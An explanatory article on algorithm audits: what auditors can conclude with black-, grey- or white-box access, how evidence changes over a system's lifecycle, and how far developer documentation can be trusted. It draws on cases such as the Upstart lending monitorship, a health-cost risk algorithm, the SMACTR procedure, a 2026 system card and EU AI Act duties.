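# Algorithm audits: what they can establish, from design records to third-party review, and where limited interpretability stops them

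## What is an algorithm audit?

An algorithm audit is an examination of an automated system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. Audits are carried out by the companies that run the systems and by outside consultants, regulators, journalists and academics. The systems range from fairly small statistical models that rank job applicants or price loans to the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Outsiders usually cannot see how such a system works, and with modern machine learning the engineers who built it often cannot fully explain it either. Much of the subject therefore concerns what an auditor can conclude without a full explanation of the system.

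For example, since 2014 the American company Upstart has run a platform that uses machine learning to decide who gets a consumer loan and at what price, partly from unusual data such as education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study concluding that people who attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the study. That December the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the platform as a neutral monitor. The firm published four reports, the last of which was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

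### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. ISO had things like a factory's quality controls in mind, but the definition also fits algorithm audits, which have an object, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

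An algorithm audit can examine a model, a system or an organisation. At Upstart, for example, the model predicts how likely a borrower is to default or to repay early. The system around it uses those predictions to estimate the loan's cash flow, and then to set an interest rate and approve or reject the loan. The organisation chooses the data, markets the loans and decides when to replace the model. Finding no problems in the model does not show that the system or the organisation has none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the risk of the whole from one part in isolation.

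An audit's criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the company's own promises, and the choice of criteria can determine whether a system passes. One common measure of discrimination in lending is the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of a protected group divided by the approval rate of a comparison group. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.85. The lender would pass under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from American employment regulation, which sets the threshold at 0.80, but fail under the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax recommended for Upstart.

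Sometimes an audit's criteria conflict. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The two sides used the same data but defined fairness differently, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that an auditing tool confirmed both claims.

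ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that can be verified. Auditors usually work from samples because their time is limited. ISO also distinguishes a finding, which compares some of the evidence with a criterion, from the conclusion, which weighs all the findings together. For example, Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, but added that this alone did not demonstrate a violation of fair lending law. A violation also depends on whether the model serves a legitimate business need and whether a less discriminatory model would serve it too.

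Several related activities resemble audits and often supply evidence for them. A benchmark evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of questions or past cases and reports a score. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true; an audit uses either or both to give other people grounds for confidence. For example, the accuracy of Upstart's model on last year's loans is an evaluation result, which becomes audit evidence once somebody asks whether that accuracy meets a requirement.

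An impact assessment is mostly a forecast, and the operator usually writes it. Under European data protection law, an organisation planning high-risk processing must first describe the processing, the risks to people and the measures against those risks. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) count 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation in a questionnaire used by Canada's federal government. They treat such assessments as a form of internal audit, and the distinction between the two is blurry. But a completed questionnaire records what the operator expects, and an auditor still has to find out whether the operator was right.

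Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. An audit often comes first, but many audits don't lead to a certificate. The Upstart monitorship ended with the two sides deadlocked over how close a less discriminatory model's accuracy must be to the current model's before the company should adopt it.

### From housing testers to online platforms

Algorithm audits owe at least as much to studies of racial discrimination as to accountancy. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces these studies to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers together surveyed discrimination in their own towns. There were no civil rights statutes to enforce yet, so the groups relied on information and persuasion. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies with paired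 testers. Two people of different races, matched on traits such as age and appearance, went through the same search for a home, and the researchers compared how agents and landlords treated them.

Because two people are hard to match, researchers later did much of this work with written applications instead. In a correspondence study, they send out fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex, usually the name. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four résumés to each employer. As with testers, researchers vary one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the outcome changes.

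*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. It opens with the case of SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system. Employees noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged the listings to favour its own flights. In 1984 the regulator responded with a disclosure rule that let anyone ask for the criteria used to order the flights and the importance of each.

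Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work for a modern search engine, because the code is too complicated to interpret by reading and harmful behaviour may appear only when the code processes particular data. They described five audit designs: reading the code, surveying users, querying a platform automatically, running fake user accounts, and recruiting many real people as testers. They thought the last was the most promising. They also contrasted algorithm audits with the housing studies, which had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. An algorithm audit usually targets one named company, which has the means and motive to resist.

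As Vecchione and colleagues complain, people have since come to call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including simple measurements of accuracy. Stating the object, criteria, evidence and conclusion of a given "audit" is a reasonable way to tell what it amounts to.

### Who audits, and with what access

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system, as Upstart does when it tests for disparities before every model update. In a second-party audit, a contractor or business partner does the examining. A bank would be doing this if it examined Upstart's model before funding loans through the company. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the company, as the Student Borrower Protection Center was in its 2020 study.

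Authors disagree about where independence starts. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contractual relationship to the company and puts all contractors in the second group. ISO counts an audit on the organisation's behalf as first-party and lists certification bodies as third parties, even though companies ordinarily hire them. A consultancy working for Upstart would thus be a second party on one scheme and a first party on the other. Relman Colfax's own position is awkward too. The agreement described it as an independent third-party monitor, yet Upstart had signed that agreement, so the stricter definition arguably excludes it. It is usually more informative to know who hired the auditor, and who could stop publication, than to know the label. (Laws that require audits have made the dispute a practical one.)

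Auditors also differ in what they can access. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extended them to AI and added a category for material around the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Invented loan applications go in; approvals, refusals and interest rates come out |
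| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information | The predicted probability of default behind each decision |
| White-box | The model's full weights, activations and architecture | The whole scoring model, to run, take apart or retrain |
| Outside-the-box | Material around the model | Training data, the list of variables, past test results, interviews with staff |

Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale, since an auditor can have every number in the model without knowing where the training data came from, or know the data's source without having access to the model. Auditors can't substitute one kind of access for the other. The same training data can produce many different models,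 so the data alone cannot show how the finished one behaves. Nor can auditors tell from the finished model what its developers knew or intended, which courts often care about.

An auditor's access tends to depend on their position. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, academics and the public have only black-box access, and regulators and trusted outside auditors have something in between. Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny.

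### Weights, activations and probes

White-box access doesn't settle every question about a model. Suppose the lender's scoring model is a neural network, the type of model that also underlies large language models. It consists of layers of simple calculators, called units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after setting a negative total to zero.

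Suppose one unit receives an applicant's income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and has weights of 2 for income and −1 for debt. An applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.8 gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. An applicant with the same debt but income 0.3 gives −0.2, which becomes 0. The results, 0.2 and 0, are the unit's activations. The weights come from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on past loans. After training, the unit uses the same weights to compute a new activation for each applicant.

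In this toy example, it is easy to see that the unit responds when income is high relative to debt. Units in a large network are harder to understand because most get their inputs from other units, a single decision may involve millions of them, and no engineer picked the weights or gave the units meanings. Someone with all the weights can reproduce any decision exactly, but this gives them only a complete record of the arithmetic. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her wants an answer about debt, schooling, or race. Interpretability is the degree to which people can get that sort of answer from the arithmetic. The word also refers to the methods for trying to do so.

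The problem also arises outside neural networks. The discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. Sandvig and colleagues recount that some of the programmers ended up feeding data into it and observing the output.

This difficulty has legal consequences for lenders. American law forbids them to use race in a credit model, or to use a "close proxy", a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it tracks race or another protected characteristic. Auditors can test the input variables one at a time, but a model can combine individually harmless inputs into a proxy. For example, in a population where all young renters and older homeowners belong to one ethnic group, and all young homeowners and older renters belong to another, age and housing status together determine ethnicity. If half of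 each group rents and half is young, neither fact alone gives any hint of it. Relman Colfax acknowledged that its method could not show whether Upstart's model formed such combinations internally.

An auditor can look inside a model with a probe, a small model trained to read a property from another model's activations, or sometimes from its outputs. For example, an auditor could record the network's activations for several thousand applicants of known age, train a simple classifier to identify from them who is 62 or older, and test it on new applicants. If the classifier works, the activations contain information about age, but this would not show that the network uses that information to refuse loans. Relman Colfax faced a similar limit without using a probe. Some of Upstart's input variables were good predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or over, but the firm found no evidence that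 this was the main reason they helped to predict repayment.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain the system. Auditors can examine records, logs and test results without knowing what each unit in the system means, but the lack of an explanation limits the conclusions this evidence can support.

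### Four kinds of conclusion

An audit's conclusions can usefully be sorted into four kinds, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to establish. The order is approximate because catching a very rare behaviour even once can be harder than counting how often a common one occurs.

1. A behaviour occurs. One solid case is enough. If two applications identical except for the college come back with different interest rates, and the difference persists on repetition, then the college affects the price for at least that pair. The auditor needs no theory of the model.

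2. A behaviour occurs at a measured rate. This takes a defined population, a sample from it and an allowance for chance. Relman Colfax's finding on approvals for Black applicants is of this kind. The firm gave no figure for Native American applicants, because its estimates for them were not reliable enough. A rate also belongs to one version of a system. Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished the analysis for its third report, so the monitor recommended a way of testing future versions instead of a specific replacement.

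3. The organisation followed a documented process. No amount of querying the model can establish this. The auditor needs records and people to question, and both generally come from the auditee. Relman Colfax reported, for example, that Upstart "represents" that it now uses a new technique for finding fairer models, and that the monitor had not validated the details. Even a process that a company follows faithfully may change little. The firm warned that if Upstart accepts only alternatives exactly as accurate as its current model, it may rarely or never adopt one, however elaborate the testing.

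4. A behaviour or property is absent. Here the auditor has to say something about cases that nobody examined, and a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence that any variable in Upstart's model served as a close proxy for race, and then said that it could not conclusively rule proxies out. That is a careful report of a search. To go further and state that the model contains no proxies, the firm would have needed grounds for thinking that its search would have found them.

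## What can an audit establish at each stage of a system's life?

The evidence available to an auditor changes over a system's lifecycle. The stages are purpose and design, data, training, pre-release testing, deployment, monitoring and change, and retirement, with a review after any serious incident. Early on, the auditor can read plans and question people but can't yet measure the system's behaviour. By the time there is plenty of behaviour to measure, the people who made the important decisions may have left. A fault can also enter at one stage and become measurable only at another, as happened with a well-known algorithm in American health care.

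### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these algorithms.

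The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had no contact with the algorithm's maker until they had finished. They obtained risk scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm computed each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

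The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. Its label, the quantity it was trained to predict, was total medical spending over the year.

To test for bias, the researchers used calibration, the standard that the developer of COMPAS had appealed to. A score R is calibrated across race for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

where E stands for the average. The result depended on the choice of Y. For cost, the equality roughly held: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. For health, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

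Both results hold because Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from work, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicted spending accurately was bound to rank many Black patients below white patients who were no sicker.

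The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label between them, and compared the models on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

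| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

In this experiment, the researchers traced the bias to the label without interpreting a model's internals. They needed to know what the algorithm was trained to predict, which is often secret, and to have data on what happened to the patients. The maker later repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

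The fault was the choice to predict cost, and a reviewer could have objected to it from the design alone. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. But predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the reviewer could not have said how much harm it would do. Measuring the harm required records of patients' health after the algorithm had scored them. The maker could have run part of that test beforehand on old records, but the effect on enrolment also depended on how doctors used the real scores. The doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

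### Before release

At the purpose and design stage, an auditor can read the requirements, ask who wanted the system, and compare the stated goal with the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* places label bias at this stage and has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a fault like the cost label can go unnoticed if ethical review begins only after training and validation, because a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. Design records are also the only direct evidence of whether anyone considered an alternative, but at this stage an auditor can only predict how the system will behave.

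At the next stage, the auditor also has the dataset and records of who collected it, from whom, and how. The auditor can look for people the data leaves out. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for audits inside companies, gives the example of a public collection of face photographs in which only about 22% of the people are over 45. If the developer draws its test set from the same collection, older people will be scarce there too, and a good overall score will be weak evidence that the system works for them. The auditor still can't tell how much a gap in the data will affect the finished model.

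Training leaves code, logs and candidate models that the developer discarded. These candidates matter when the criterion is whether a less discriminatory model was available, as it was at Upstart, because the released model contains no trace of them. An auditor may also find predictors that have no real connection with the outcome. The health checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. A large neural network may have no readable list of predictors to inspect.

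Pre-release testing lets an auditor measure the finished model for the first time, while faults can still be found before they affect the public. The auditor can compare error rates on held-out cases and try inputs chosen to cause failures. But a test can repeat the design's mistakes. The health algorithm, for example, would have passed a test of whether it predicted cost equally well for both races. Companies can also build products to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions, a precedent that Vadlamani and colleagues cite. And no test includes everything real users will do. After Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016, users soon got it to post abuse.

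### After release

After deployment, the auditor can examine real inputs, logs of real decisions and, eventually, outcomes. Vadlamani and colleagues adapt a list from NIST, the US standards agency, of six things to examine at this stage: whether the system still works as intended, the infrastructure around it, how people use its outputs, its security, its legal compliance, and its large-scale effects. Some of these barely exist before release. For example, nobody could have observed how the hospital's doctors responded to the risk scores before the doctors received them.

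Even then, some outcomes become known late or never. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Averages can also mislead when one model serves very different users. If teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same language model, a low overall rate of harmful output could hide a high rate in one group.

Monitoring can show gradual changes that a single test would miss. If a lender's approval rate for older applicants falls from 60% to 50% over a year, each month's figure may look normal. But the trend alone doesn't show whether the model, the applicants or the economy changed, so the auditor also needs a dated record of changes to the system.

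### Why findings expire

An audit finding describes a system as it was during the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes can make a finding about an AI system misleading within days or weeks. One cause is configuration drift, in which changes to the prompts, filters, tools or routing make the deployed system differ from the audited one. Suppose an auditor finds that a bank's chatbot never reveals other customers' details, and a month later the bank gives it a tool for searching account records. The model's weights are the same, but the auditor tested the chatbot before it had access to those details.

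Retraining changes the model's weights. Because training mixes all the data together, new examples meant to fix errors for one group can alter results for others. Raji and colleagues repeat the engineering maxim "Change Anything Change Everything". After retraining, the old test results give some reason to expect similar behaviour, but only a new test can confirm it.

A finding can also go out of date when the company changes nothing, because the mix of users or conditions outside the system can change. If a system has an error rate of 2% for experienced users and 10% for beginners, and 90% of users are experienced, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If beginners grow to half of all users, it rises to 6%. Similarly, if Black patients gained better access to care, cost would become a better stand-in for need, and the 2019 figures would overstate the bias.

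An audit report should therefore state the conditions under which its findings hold. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the system, and defining which changes require a new evaluation. For a decision system, it makes sense to add the population, dates, cut-offs and outcome measure. The hospital study's main figures, for example, apply to one algorithm with a cost label and a 97th-percentile cut-off, at one hospital, from 2013 to 2015.

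Brundage and colleagues propose timing audits according to how quickly things change. They suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after training runs, releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of configuration and behaviour. A certificate would be flagged or downgraded automatically when one of its conditions was no longer met. By the same logic, a new label, cut-off, data source or group of users should trigger at least a repeat of the affected tests, even if the company considers the change routine.

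There is no settled rule for how large a change to a system should void its audit. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but Brundage and colleagues report no consensus on an equivalent for AI. Audits won't last long if every edit to a prompt voids them, but if only large changes do, a series of small ones can produce a system that nobody has examined.

### Incidents and retirement

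An incident review starts from a harm and works backwards through what people did with the system's output, the output itself, the configuration at the time and the input. It can uncover combinations of faults that nobody thought to test, such as a model error that an operator would normally catch and a new screen layout that hid it. A single incident can't establish how often a system fails, because the reviewer rarely knows how many similar cases went well or how many failures nobody reported.

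Public incident databases help auditors decide where to look, but they are weak evidence about causes. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a study of audit tools, notes that these databases often rely on second-hand reports and may not examine the harm in depth. To establish a cause, a reviewer usually needs the operator's logs. If the operator didn't save the configuration, the reviewer may be unable to reproduce the failure.

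Very little published work covers audits at retirement. In principle, an auditor can then compare a system's whole record with its original purpose, and check what has happened to its data and to anything that still depends on it. For example, in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) examined a tool for tagging business documents after a large private firm had abandoned it. They interviewed four employees and learned that management had pushed for the tool partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI. The team hadn't properly consulted the intended users, and one employee described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool never got past testing. The interviews revealed a fault from the start of the project, but one of the four employees had joined too late to know how it began. Auditors also can't run further tests if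 a company has deleted the model or its data.

### SMACTR, an internal audit procedure

Much of this evidence disappears unless somebody collects it while the work is going on. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an internal audit to collect it. Its name, SMACTR, stands for its five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees audits the system before launch against the company's own AI principles. The paper illustrates the steps with two invented projects, a child abuse screening tool and a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth.

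In scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements, confirm which principles apply, and look at similar systems elsewhere. They barely examine the system itself. For the proposed use, they produce a social impact assessment and an ethical review that includes input from independent experts and marginalised groups. The worst likely outcome for the photo booth is an annoyed or excluded customer, whereas an error by the screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

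In the mapping stage, auditors establish who built what by interviewing the people involved. They produce a map of stakeholders, a map of the development process and a report on the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the smile detector, one possible failure is that the camera doesn't respond to people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people.

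During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to confirm that the expected documents exist. These include a datasheet, which describes the training data, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and performance. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it. A document written during the audit may be useful, but it is poor evidence of what the team considered beforehand.

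During testing, auditors use the list of possible failures to choose inputs that might cause them. They produce test results and a chart that ranks each risk by likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurs in the tests, and take severity from the earlier interviews and impact assessment.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They also write a summary report and assemble a "design history file", modelled on the one that American medical-device makers must keep, so that later readers can reconstruct the main decisions. In the invented cases, the company goes ahead with the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces and turning the smile trigger off by default, but may pause or cancel the screening tool.

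Most of this works without an explanation of the model, so SMACTR is useful for showing that an organisation followed a process. It is less useful for deciding whether the outcome is acceptable. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a classifier's performance across groups must be, but don't set a threshold. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. Both cases are invented, so the paper can't show how often the procedure catches real faults. Someone might have questioned the health algorithm's cost label during scoping, but only if they knew that equally sick patients generate different costs.

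### Tools and third-party assurance

It is hard to tell how widely companies use SMACTR. Ojewale and colleagues cite the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, in which only 7% of 152 practitioners used a standardised framework for their overall audit protocol.

Their own study catalogued 390 audit tools, including checklists and guidebooks as well as software, and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations in North America and Europe. They sorted the tools by stage of the audit, not by stage of the system's life. More than 180 tools help set or manage standards, and more than 110 analyse performance. Just over 40 help discover harms, and a similar number collect data from outside the company. Only about a dozen provide controlled access to a company's models and data, about as many support campaigns for change after an audit, and two help communicate results.

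There are many tools for design checklists and pre-release tests, but few for finding harms after deployment and getting something done about them. A low count doesn't by itself prove a need, and the catalogue covers mostly English-language tools from Western organisations. But practitioners described the same gaps in interviews. They struggled to involve the people a system affects and to obtain data, and one said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data". Even where tools were plentiful, some found the standards vague or too focused on fairness. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later summary of the research, puts the catalogue at over 400 tools and still describes them as too narrowly focused on evaluation.

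Kim and colleagues built their 2026 prototype partly to turn frameworks like SMACTR into something outsiders could apply to real systems. They call it "assurance" because they associate audits with punishment after the fact, though it fits ISO's definition of an audit. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities affected, then interviews them about each stage from the original purpose to monitoring. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, and uses a scoring grid to rate the process and the outcome separately at each stage, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system then gets one of four grades, including "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which prevents a lack of evidence from being treated as a clean result.

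The researchers tried the prototype on the abandoned tagging tool and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people involved in the housing project. One intended user wanted concrete information about the system's effects on people seeking housing but had no way to get it. Another participant said three successive teams had worked on the system.

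The researchers also gave each of six experts in AI auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation of the prototype. Most thought it comprehensive and usable. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. Another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

These are early tests, and they covered only part of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they relied on what people told them and barely tested the outcome ratings. Nor did they follow either organisation to see whether it improved. (The accounting firm PwC, which could plausibly sell such services, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the work.)

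Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that has resources for only limited scrutiny may get the most from an outside review while it is still deciding what to build. That seems right for the tagging tool, since a few conversations with the intended users might have saved the whole expense. The health algorithm is a harder case, because an early reviewer would have had to challenge standard industry practice without any figures from the system itself.

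## How far can an auditor rely on the developer's documentation?

Developers write most of the documents that auditors read, and on some points an auditor has only the developer's account. How far the auditor can rely on that account depends largely on whether they can check it against evidence the developer would find hard to alter.

### The main documents

Datasheets and model cards, two documents on SMACTR's checklist, both came from researchers. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of specifications. In a datasheet, the people who built a dataset answer questions about why they collected the data, what it contains, how they obtained and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, in which developers would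 state a model's test conditions and limitations and report its performance separately for groups such as women and men.

Other formats have since joined these two.

| Document | Subject | What an auditor can look up in it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Who is in the data, and how the developer got it |
| Model card | A trained model | What the model is for, and how well it works for different groups |
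| System card | A model together with its safeguards | What the developer tested before release, and the results |
| Technical file | A high-risk system under EU law | How the provider designed and tested the system |
| Automatic log | A system in use | What the system did, and when |
| Audit card | An evaluation | Who ran it, with what access, and who paid |

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed the last of these after reviewing 25 earlier works on evaluation. An audit card has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also name the changes that would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training. A card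 for the Upstart monitorship, for example, would have recorded that the company and its critics had agreed on the monitor.

### A system card from 2026

The longest of these documents now come from the companies that build large language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, runs to more than 240 pages. It begins with tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, and then covers hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, and safety when the model acts as an agent. The longest chapter, at over 70 pages, assesses whether the model behaves as the company intends and includes some analysis of the model's activations. The last two chapters cover the model's possible welfare and its general capabilities.

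The section on training data and process takes up less than a page. It describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but doesn't name any individual dataset. An auditor couldn't use it in place of a datasheet.

Most of the evidence in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 comes from the company's own tests, though outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, contributed some. Unless the card specifies otherwise, the results come from the final snapshot of the model (a copy saved at a given point in training) with its safeguards on. Whether the safeguards are on can change a conclusion. Without them, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the hacking tests, but with them the two performed about equally well.

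Six days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected one test condition in a section on teams of AI agents, from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. A model with more tokens can do more work on a task, so the same score means something different under the two conditions. A reader with only the card would have been unlikely to notice the mistake, but someone with the original run's settings could have found it in minutes. The dated correction at the front is good practice because it lets later readers see which version an earlier reader relied on.

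### What European law requires

Companies mostly choose what goes into a system card. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, is more prescriptive. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must keep a technical file with the contents listed in *Annex IV*. These include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system was designed to optimise for. The file must also contain datasheets on the origin, selection and cleaning of the training data, accuracy figures for particular groups, a history of changes, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Under such a rule, the maker of the American health algorithm would have had to record that the algorithm predicted cost.

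According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the systems' operation. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

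*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a typical log of inputs, outputs and model versions is inadequate where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who should check what. This fits the hospital study, where a complete log of risk scores would not have shown why doctors corrected so little of the bias.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. In October only one standard, on quality management, was finished, according to *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

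| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Public summary of a general-purpose model's training content | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Technical files and logs for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Technical files and logs for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

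High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so many older systems may be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical file.

The duties already in force concern general-purpose models, including large language models. Under *Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), their providers must document how they trained and tested a model, along with the results, and give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, on request. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The public therefore gets the summary and the AI Office can request the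 documentation, but these provisions give an independent auditor no automatic right to that documentation.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

Suppose a lender's model card states that the model correctly predicts repayment for 91% of borrowers over 62. An auditor asks for the test report behind the figure, which identifies the test as run 118. The log for run 118 should give the date, the settings, the raw results and the exact versions of the model and the test data, such as model 3.2 and test set 7.

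The auditor can now recompute the 91% from the raw results, open test set 7 to see which borrowers are in it, and check whether the lender still uses model 3.2 to make decisions. Any of these steps can undermine the claim. The set may contain only 45 borrowers over 62, of whom the model got 41 right, or the lender may have moved to model 3.4. Somebody may also have replaced the contents of set 7 with newer data and kept the name, so nobody can reproduce the original test.

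Ordinary engineering tools can prevent the last problem. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the EU logging duty, recommends giving every dataset version its own identifier and every run a unique number. Engineers can use these to reconstruct the whole process that produced a model. But the developer has to use the tools from the beginning, because an auditor who arrives later can't create the missing identifiers.

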